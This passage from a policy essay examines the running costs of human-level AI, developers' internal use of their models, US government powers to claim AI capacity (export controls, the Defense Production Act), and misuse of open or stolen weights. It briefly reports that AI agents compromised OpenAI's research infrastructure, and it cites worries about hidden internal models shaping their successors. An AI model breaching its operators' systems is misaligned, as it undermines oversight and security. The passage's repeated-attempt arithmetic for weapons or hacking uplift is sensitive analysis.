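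Customers get nothing in the last two rows, but for different reasons. When the AI costs $20 an hour to run, the company is short of chips. If it could rent another 10,000, it would earn $80 on every hour it sold. At $200 an hour, more chips wouldn't help these customers, because the company would lose $100 on every hour it sold them, while still gaining $300 from each hour of research. In both cases, a few rich buyers might still get access, because a customer with work worth more than $500 an hour could outbid the researchers.

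The $500 is the hardest of these numbers to know. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing as another limit on research progress that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. A thousand AI researchers would be worth much less to a company that had no chips left to test their ideas.

Developers also pay less than their customers for the same work. According to R&D World, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38 percent to more than 70 percent, and later put the margin on Claude Opus 4.8 above 85 percent. At 85 percent, the computing that a customer buys for $100 costs the developer $15. If a job needs that much computing and its result is worth $50, running it would make financial sense for the developer but not for the customer.

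The developer has that advantage only when it has chips that customers wouldn't otherwise use, for example at night. When customers are waiting for every chip, using $15 of computing itself means giving up a $100 sale.

### What Anthropic's computing bill paid for

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to the documents it filed for its stock market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

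Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, and at least about $6 billion went to everything else. At $2 per chip-hour, $6 billion is enough to rent nearly 700,000 chips for the whole half-year.

The $6 billion for research and development includes training new models and running experiments, so it is only an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on using finished models for its own work. The true figure was probably much lower. The spending therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff used twice as much of Claude's time as its customers did.

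Training is also hard to separate from use. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model attempts many problems, and a program adjusts the model's weights to favor whatever worked. These attempts require a lot of inference, but no employee needs the answers.

Even the upper limit would buy little work if a human-level system were very expensive. At $2,000 an hour, $6 billion would buy 3 million hours of work, about as much as 3,000 people do in six months, and Anthropic would have nothing left for training. At 20 cents an hour, the same money would buy as much work as 30 million people do in six months.

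The bill can also be used to check SemiAnalysis' estimates. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was $16.286 billion, so the computing needed to serve customers cost less than 19 cents per dollar of sales, which means customers paid on average more than five times what the computing cost. That average covers both expensive and cheap models, and it leaves out salaries and every other cost of running the business.

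Sales also pay for research. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, so investors were covering most of the bill. By the second quarter of 2026, that had fallen to 48 cents, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, and customers were paying for all of its computing, including experiments. My 10,000-chip example leaves this out because it holds the number of chips fixed. Over a year or two, a company that sells more can rent more chips, so keeping a model private is less attractive than it appears in the example.

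### How much AI OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's figures are more direct evidence of internal use because they measure what its own staff do with AI agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

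According to the September post, OpenAI measured success up to July by using an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and estimate how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If it used the same method in November, the 46 percent applies only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate and that had a clear result. Researchers probably delegate the work they expect agents to do well, so the agents' success rate on all research tasks of that length would be lower.

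Longer tasks still needed supervision. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September post. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at about 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code. That code helps determine how much a model costs to run, so agents that often fail at writing it can't yet do much on their own to lower their running costs.

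The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen puts the top researchers' use at $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, so it roughly quadrupled in two or three months. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. This growth can't last long, since another year of monthly doubling would take the median to nearly $10 million a day.

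The August figures also give a rough estimate of the hourly cost of an agent's work. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day and the next 40 percent at least $600, so the average across all users was at least $940. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for 3.1 such days, or about 25 hours. If the two figures cover the same work, an hour of an agent's work cost at least $38 at list prices. That is already about as expensive as an office worker in a rich country, though the agents were far from able to do a researcher's whole job.

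Heavy token use doesn't prove that the work is valuable. OpenAI's researchers presumably don't pay for their own tokens, so some of the spending may go to work that no outside customer would buy. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The median researcher's usage would cost $600,000 at list price, but OpenAI spent less than that on the computing. If its margins were like Anthropic's average, it spent about $110,000. An outside laboratory that wanted to work the same way would have to pay the list price or negotiate a discount.

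### Who else could work this way

A ChatGPT Pro subscription at $200 a month costs $2,400 a year, and OpenAI's median researcher used that much worth of AI in a day. The gap in use is smaller than these figures suggest, because a subscription can include more use than the same money buys by the token, but it would still be very large.

Most businesses couldn't match OpenAI either. Anthropic's customers who spent at least $100,000 a year spent an average of $2.2 million, enough for fewer than four people to use as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher. A laboratory with 100 researchers would need $60 million a year to match that use, more than the entire $50 million budget of the college in the earlier example. A large drug company or bank could afford this if it expected the work to be profitable.

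Falling prices will help outsiders but may not let them catch up. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, then a year from now the same work will cost $60,000 to $120,000 per researcher. By then OpenAI's researchers will probably be using more AI and better models.

A smaller laboratory can also get much of the benefit for less money. It doesn't need agents for every task, and Ord's estimates suggest that agents cost much less per hour of human work on shorter tasks. But it can't easily copy the habit of trying many approaches at once and discarding most of them, which makes sense only when computing is cheap compared with a researcher's time.

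### How long developers have a model first

An outside laboratory can't buy access to a model that isn't for sale. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians elsewhere could read the result, but only OpenAI could choose which problems the model worked on.

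Mathematicians got the Erdős proof even though OpenAI hadn't released the model that produced it. But a developer that used the same kind of model to find a better way of training its next one would have good reason to keep the discovery secret, so published results probably leave out the gains that developers most want to keep private. It is also unclear from the proof why OpenAI hadn't released the model, which may have been too expensive to sell or still unfinished.

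For several other models, public dates give a minimum for the developer's lead over the public. OpenAI had results from a preview of o3 in December 2024 and released a different version of o3 four months later. Anthropic's chosen partners got Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public could use Fable 5. OpenAI was running experiments on models of the Astra class by July 20, 2026, and ARC Prize had tested GPT-6 Astra by September, between six and ten weeks later. Each company must have had a working model before the earlier date in each case, so the real leads were longer.

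A developer doesn't necessarily get the full benefit of its model during that time. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing for Astra experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted the model to more secure research environments, which slowed its own researchers for a while.

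In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Most of the freed computing therefore stayed in this research instead of going to other uses, such as serving customers. One week is thin evidence, but it fits the example of a company that values its own research above extra sales.

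Leads of two to four months are short compared with the two or three years that a high price could keep a system out of reach. But a few months could matter a great deal if the developer used them to improve its next model, because it might then have a new private lead by the time customers got the old model.

### Hidden use and the pressure to sell

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will "first, and maybe exclusively," exist inside the companies that build them. A company that keeps its best system private can use it to automate the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and speed up its progress without competitors or regulators seeing how. Apollo worried that a company could gain a great deal of power this way before anyone outside noticed, and that a system with harmful goals could influence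 the design of its successors.

Anthropic's filing supports the first part of this argument. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to give its own researchers the best model first.

Safety rules that apply only at public release would not cover this period. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release makes sense for products such as cars, where the main danger is to the customer, but isn't enough for AI. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A test before public release would have come too late, because this happened inside the company. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service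 it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions.

Outsiders know about companies' internal use of AI mostly because companies choose to disclose it. OpenAI said in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track how far AI is automating AI research, and that it would keep publishing figures even without a requirement. Anthropic disclosed how it divides its computing because it wanted to sell shares. A private company that disclosed neither could be using a far better model than the one it sold, and its customers would have trouble finding out.

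However, developers are under strong pressure to sell. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to years of payments for computing, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If Anthropic had kept a much better model to itself during those months, it would have given up sales it badly wanted.

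The pressure isn't immediate, though. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, almost 15 times its computing bill for the half-year. That would cover nearly two years of payments on its computing contracts at the rate due over the next twelve months, even if it sold nothing.

Shareholders would also have difficulty forcing a release. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters after the listing. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally be able to choose a majority of the board. Investors who wanted Anthropic to sell a model it was keeping for research couldn't outvote the founders, though they could sell their shares.

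To compete, a developer also only needs to sell a model about as good as its rivals', which may not be its best. A company that is six months ahead can sell an older system at a healthy margin and spend the money running the newer one for itself. Customers would have little reason to leave, since nobody else would be selling anything better.

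## How governments have claimed early, priority or exclusive access

A developer that can turn away customers and outvote its shareholders may still have to obey its government. In 2026 the US government asked to see new models before anyone else, delayed one public release, and barred foreigners from using two other models. It also threatened to use a law from the Korean War to get a model on its own terms. It took these actions because of security concerns and a dispute over military uses of AI, not because of running costs. But a government that couldn't get enough human-level AI could use the same powers to claim capacity, and the shortage would strengthen its case for using some of them.

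### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

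The government's 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If partners had the model for nine weeks before its public release, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, the public would get it about three months after the government.

Access to a model doesn't guarantee the capacity to run it, and the order sets aside no chips or new money. If a human-level system cost $2,000 an hour, running ten instances around the clock for 30 days would cost $14.4 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. Running ten thousand would cost $14.4 billion. So early access would let the government learn what a very expensive model can do, but the government could use it only for a few important tasks.

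The order may also widen access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organizations could pay for much time on an expensive system. The order relies on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how agencies will pay for the expanded tools and services.

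Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details with developers. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, but it was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some of the technical tests should stay classified but argues for a public threshold so that developers can tell whether the government is reviewing them.

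Some details of Trump's AI framework have leaked. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it doesn't restrict open models once a developer has released them, and it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces." A developer that doesn't care about that, such as a Chinese one, has no reason to take part.

### Choosing the first customers for GPT-5.6

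OpenAI went through a similar process before the framework existed. It gave about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 and released the model to the public on July 9. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as "vetted by the federal government," which would mean the government did more than receive their names. OpenAI also said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

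Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on June 26 that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI therefore presumably had enough chips for a public launch, and neither cost nor capacity explains the 13-day delay. No one else could have joined the 20 partners with access by paying more.

Critics argue that the government is now licensing AI models in practice, though the executive order rules out a mandatory license. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress points to the government's approval of the public launch, which Axios reported on July 8, and to the export controls the government put on Anthropic's models in June. The think tank argues that no developer would regard a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In *License to model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer emphasizes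 the administration's position that the framework is voluntary and is meant to balance US leadership in AI against growing worries about cybersecurity.

The critics seem right about the pressure, since OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted. But a 13-day delay is weak evidence that the government would keep a model from the public for long. The Center for American Progress, which opposes much of what the administration does, accepts that there may have been legitimate reasons to act against Mythos.

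The power to choose early customers matters more when early access lasts longer. The Center for American Progress imagines the president secretly approving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. The advantage would be small if everyone could buy the model two weeks later. If high running costs kept most buyers from using the model for two years, the government could decide who had it during that time through its choice of partners, unless the developer also sold it to anyone who could pay.

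### The June export order

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners." Anthropic shut off the models for everyone, including Americans, and began restoring access on July 1.

The shutdown was probably complete because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreigners. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. An AI company may have little more than a customer's email address and payment card, and a business customer may have employees from dozens of countries.

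Allied governments therefore lost access along with everyone else. Before June, Anthropic had extended its Mythos program, Project Glasswing, to organizations abroad. A ban on foreigners would cut off these partners, however carefully Anthropic had vetted them. Months later, it was still unclear whether developers could share covered models with friendly governments under the secret framework.

The interruption lasted 19 days and did limited damage, partly because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days. If a hospital system or a foreign ministry had spent a year organizing its work around human-level AI, losing it for 19 days could do much more damage. Lower prices wouldn't reduce that risk and might increase it, since more organizations would depend on the AI.

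The export order also shows that a government can act with little warning. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory license for releasing AI models. The disclaimer covers only that order's section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department used separate powers for the export order.

### The Defense Production Act

Export controls take a model away from some users, while the Defense Production Act lets the government require a supplier to fill its order before those of other customers. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to give the president power over private industry for national defense. Agencies routinely place these priority orders, called rated orders, including for software and computer services, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

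The act also gives the president a much broader power, called allocation, to distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Presidents have rarely used it since, although the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

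Before controlling how a material is distributed to civilians, the president has to conclude that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its defense needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A president would have trouble arguing this about a cheap AI service that several companies sell. It would be much easier if one company had the only human-level system and could run only a few thousand instances of it.

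In early December 2026, most of the Defense Production Act was about to expire. Congress had already extended it from January 30 to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill then moved the date to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 and became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

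If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, but they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. An agency that expected a shortage of AI could therefore protect itself by signing a broad contract before the lapse.

A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but let the president use rated orders and allocation only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The new limit might not restrain a determined president much, because the president declares national emergencies.

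The Trump administration has used the Defense Production Act aggressively. On March 13, 2026, the Department of Energy used it to order Sable Offshore, an oil company, to resume pumping in California. The order overrode state regulators, who had kept Sable's pipeline shut after a 2015 oil spill (Dodge and Tucker, 2026, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*). It went well beyond getting an existing product first, because it made a company run its equipment against a state's wishes.

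### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The administration considered similar pressure on Anthropic in February 2026. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, already had Anthropic's Claude and wanted to remove limits on how it could use the model, so the dispute wasn't about a shortage.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the Pentagon could use Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall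 of 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to give in. If it refused, the Pentagon would treat the company as a danger to national security, labeling it a supply chain risk and keeping it from working with the military, its contractors or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat Anthropic as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

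Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon carried out its first threat. The Pentagon never carried out its second threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has had to decide whether that would be legal. Some experts thought using the law this way would be unprecedented, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

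Anthropic sued over the supply chain label, winning one ruling and losing another. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, a decision that Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called a major legal victory for Anthropic. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation the Pentagon had made under another law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

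An earlier ruling in the Washington case is a better guide to what might happen in a shortage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. They were reluctant to override the military's judgment. Judges might be similarly reluctant if a developer challenged a wartime order for scarce human-level AI.

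Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from." A government that can switch suppliers has less need to force one to cooperate. If only one company had a human-level system, the Pentagon couldn't easily drop that company and would have more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

### How a rated order for inference would work

A hypothetical company can run 10,000 instances of a human-level system, each on 100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, an instance costs $200 an hour. The company uses 1,000 instances for its own research and has promised 6,000 to large customers under long contracts. Smaller firms that pay by the hour use 2,500, and individual subscribers share the remaining 500.

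The Pentagon then orders 3,000 instances for a year. At cost, this comes to about $5.3 billion, less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. The order has a DO rating, the lower of two priority levels, which puts it ahead of every unrated commercial order. The company has to accept the order because it already sells this service and the Pentagon accepts its usual terms. The company has no idle instances, so it has to take 3,000 from someone already using them.

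Later the Pentagon orders another 5,000 with a DX rating. According to the website PolicyRisk, a DX order goes ahead of all others, including DO orders. The table shows what could happen if the company protects its research first and its largest customers second.

| User | Instances at first | After the DO order | After the DX order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Company's own research | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
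| Large customers | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Smaller firms | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual subscribers | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller firms and subscribers lose all their access in the first round. The act puts the government ahead of other customers but doesn't rank those customers, so the company could instead cut all of those customers' access by 30 percent or give up some of its research. But it would have a strong commercial reason to protect its largest customers, since a few of them may bring in much of its revenue, as they do at Anthropic.

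In an ordinary shortage, a firm with an urgent problem can outbid someone else for an hour of work. Here, 3,000 instances are no longer for sale at any price, so the customers who lost access can bid only for what is left. The AI company can't auction capacity to the Pentagon either, because the rules for rated orders prohibit charging the government more than other customers pay for comparable work.

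A rated order takes a lot from other users only if instances are scarce compared with what the government wants, and they would be less scarce if they cost less to run. If each instance needed a tenth of a chip, the same million chips could run 10 million instances, and an order for 3,000 would take 0.03 percent of them. The government might want more instances at that lower cost, but even 300,000 would take only 3 percent.

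People who have never used the system could also lose capacity. A supplier with a rated order has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If the company rents more chips to fill the Pentagon's order, the cloud provider has to put that request ahead of unrated orders. A university that rents chips for climate research might then lose them to an AI order it knows nothing about.

Allocation could instead let a president who controlled all 10,000 instances give 3,000 to the military, reserve 2,000 for hospitals and power companies, and leave the rest to the market. Some users who couldn't afford the system might then get access. But the president would have to justify each decision as necessary for national defense, and a small business or a student would have trouble qualifying.

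### Whether the act applies to AI models

Few lawyers would dispute that the government can use the Defense Production Act to place the simplest kind of rated order, in which it buys the same AI service as everyone else and gets it first. Rozenshtein calls that power well established. In 2023, President Joe Biden used a different part of the act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, which makes it harder to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all.

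It is harder to say what happens if the government wants different terms of use. By default, suppliers can refuse a rated order if the buyer won't accept their regular terms or wants something they don't supply, but the Commerce Department can override this. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government could have argued that Claude without the contract restrictions was the same product, because its weights and abilities would not change. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold an unrestricted version to nobody.

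Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. But the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when officials claim vast powers under vague laws, and it used that reasoning to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs.

The government would have a weaker case if it ordered a company to retrain a model without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The company could also argue that its training decisions are a form of speech and that the government can't force it to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power.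 But the FBI was relying on a much weaker law.

Under the default rules, a supplier can refuse a rated order for something that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. The Commerce Department could try to override this exception too, but until it did, a developer that kept its best model for its own research might be safer from rated orders than one that sold access. That would give a company that feared such orders one more reason to keep a human-level system private.

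A company might give in long before a court answered any of these questions. Refusing a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein thinks a company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. The possibility of an order can also change what a company agrees to in negotiations. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic.

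### Payment and seizure

The government pays for what it uses under a rated order, so the supplier may lose little. If the Pentagon buys 3,000 instances at the usual price, the company's revenue stays about the same. The act also protects suppliers from paying damages for contracts they break in order to comply, so a long-term contract gives the company's largest customers less security than it appears to.

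Customers who lose their AI instances to a rated order would probably get no compensation from the government. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, but the Supreme Court limited what counts as taking in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel cheaply, which it lost when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. The court ruled that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.

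Seizing the data center or the model weights would be much harder to justify. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It found that no law authorized the seizure and that being commander in chief didn't give Truman the power to take private factories to keep production going.

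The Defense Production Act let the president requisition property at the time, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he hadn't followed its procedures, which they considered too slow. That power lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The act's text would therefore give a president who wanted to seize an AI company's computers today less support than it gave Truman.

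*Youngstown* doesn't rule out every seizure. Congress could pass a new law authorizing one, and a 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders for "articles or materials." It is unclear whether an AI model's answers would count as either. If a data center's owner obeyed rated orders, the government would have little reason to seize it, since it could get most of the capacity without running the machines itself.

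### Buying and owning capacity

A government can also avoid these legal problems by buying AI on the open market before a shortage begins. On June 5, three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defense and intelligence agencies to work with companies to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals." It also calls for better protection of AI data centers. According to DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, this is meant to guard the data centers and the models from foreign adversaries.

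The agencies would struggle to provide access "broadly" if each instance of the system needed many chips. At 100 chips each, giving 100,000 analysts an instance would take 10 million chips, more than the five leading developers together were using at the end of 2025. The agencies would have to limit the system to a small part of their staff or take a large share of the country's AI capacity from other users.

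The government could also own the chips. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposed using the Defense Production Act to buy AI chips for a public cloud, so the act would supply researchers with hardware instead of taking capacity from them.

The European Union already has a system, designed mainly for science, for sharing publicly funded computers. Its EuroHPC partnership with national governments buys supercomputers, and the EU gets a share of the computing time in proportion to what it paid. Under a 2021 regulation, commercial services can use at most 20 percent of the EU's share. The rest is for research and public services. Scientists apply for time by submitting proposals, so a small university can get time it couldn't afford to rent.

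EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100, and the EU paid about half the cost. If a human-level system needed 1,000 chips per instance, JUPITER could run about 24 instances, and the EU would control about 12 of them. At 100 chips per instance, the EU would have about 120. That many instances could help some research groups with their most important problems, but wouldn't be enough for Europe's universities and hospitals.

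The EU would also need a model to run on these chips. If no open-weight model was good enough, it would have to ask a developer for permission to install its model, and the Commerce Department could use an export order to stop a US developer from agreeing.

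## Whether running costs hinder the misuse of open or stolen models

Anyone with enough chips, including criminals and hostile states, can run an open-weight model without its developer's help. Someone who stole the weights of a company's best model could do the same. In both cases the developer could no longer monitor requests, block dangerous ones or close the user's account. But if human-level AI were very expensive to run, the weights might be of little use to someone who couldn't pay for the computing.

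### What the weights are worth without the computing

In October 2025, Ord imagined that training stalls at about the level of GPT-5 while developers multiply the inference for each task by 100. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for that inference. If inference is most of the cost of using the model at scale, the theft saves relatively little. Open-weight models become less attractive to ordinary users for the same reason, and Ord thought they would also become less worrying as a way for dangerous abilities to spread.

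A thief might save more than this suggests, because Anthropic's customers paid on average more than five times what the computing cost. A thief who ran the model as efficiently as Anthropic would avoid over four-fifths of the price, but few could, because a single user can't fill the batches that make tokens cheap. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, a token cost about 330 times as much with one user as with a full batch. For many kinds of work, paying the developer could be cheaper than running a stolen copy. A criminal would probably want the weights mainly because nobody could then refuse a request.

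Ord made an exception for people who need only a few answers, such as someone looking for information that would help them get chemical or biological weapons. Such a person can afford to spend heavily on each question. Inference scaling also gives them more models to choose from, because a weaker model may reach the necessary level with enough computation.

The difference between a few successes and many can be very large. Suppose each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts cost n × c, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

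1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 60 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At $1,000 per attempt, they cost $60,000. A group that wanted 10,000 successes would need about 200,000 attempts, which would cost $200 million.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail every time. The user also has to recognize a success. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked. Someone without scientific training who asked for help with a biological weapon might get 60 different answers and have no safe or quick way to find the right one. Ord's exception therefore seems stronger for hacking than for his own example, at least when the user relies on the model for expertise they lack.

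### The hardware needed to load a model

Before paying for any task, the user needs enough memory to hold the model:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. The table shows how much memory its weights take up and how many 80-gigabyte H100 chips are needed to hold them.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | H100 chips | Rent per hour at $2 per chip |
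|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,632 GB | 21 | $42 |
| 1 | 816 GB | 11 | $22 |
| 0.5 | 408 GB | 6 | $12 |

Using fewer bytes saves memory but stores each number less precisely, which can make the model worse.

The model can also run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The weights would fit on one of them at half a byte per parameter, so Meta was probably using about one byte per parameter. That takes up 816 of the two machines' 1,024 gigabytes and leaves the rest for the operating system and the text the model is working on. The headline of a report by Bell (2026), *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*, also gives the requirement as a terabyte of memory.

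Two desktops can run Muse Spark Open fast enough for one person but not for a large operation. The model uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, so at one byte per parameter, a computer has to read 42 gigabytes per token. A Mac Studio reads 1.2 terabytes per second, which limits it to about 29 tokens per second, or 2.5 million a day. Two machines would produce up to twice as many if they could both read at once without delay.

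People who can't afford the desktops can rent. Meta lists seven online services where people can use the model without special hardware. These services can watch for misuse, as the developer of a closed model can. Someone who rents bare chips and installs the model themselves gets more privacy, at about $22 an hour for Muse Spark Open.

A stolen frontier model might be much larger. With ten times as many parameters at one byte each, it would need at least 102 chips, which would rent for $204 an hour. Five hours would cost about $1,000, and a year of continuous use about $1.8 million. The thief would also need software to divide the model among the chips. Meta made Muse Spark Open work with widely used programs, but a stolen model might depend on its developer's private software. That could stop an amateur, but a competent criminal group or an intelligence agency could probably solve the problem.

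Loading a model is therefore a modest obstacle for anyone who can rent the hardware. Each task could cost much more, because the system may have to reason for a long time or make many attempts.

### What a long hacking attempt costs

The best public evidence on the cost of a dangerous task comes from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each gave models from November 2025 and earlier much larger budgets than usual on private sets of hacking exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of action.

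AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models made good use of larger token budgets. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget.

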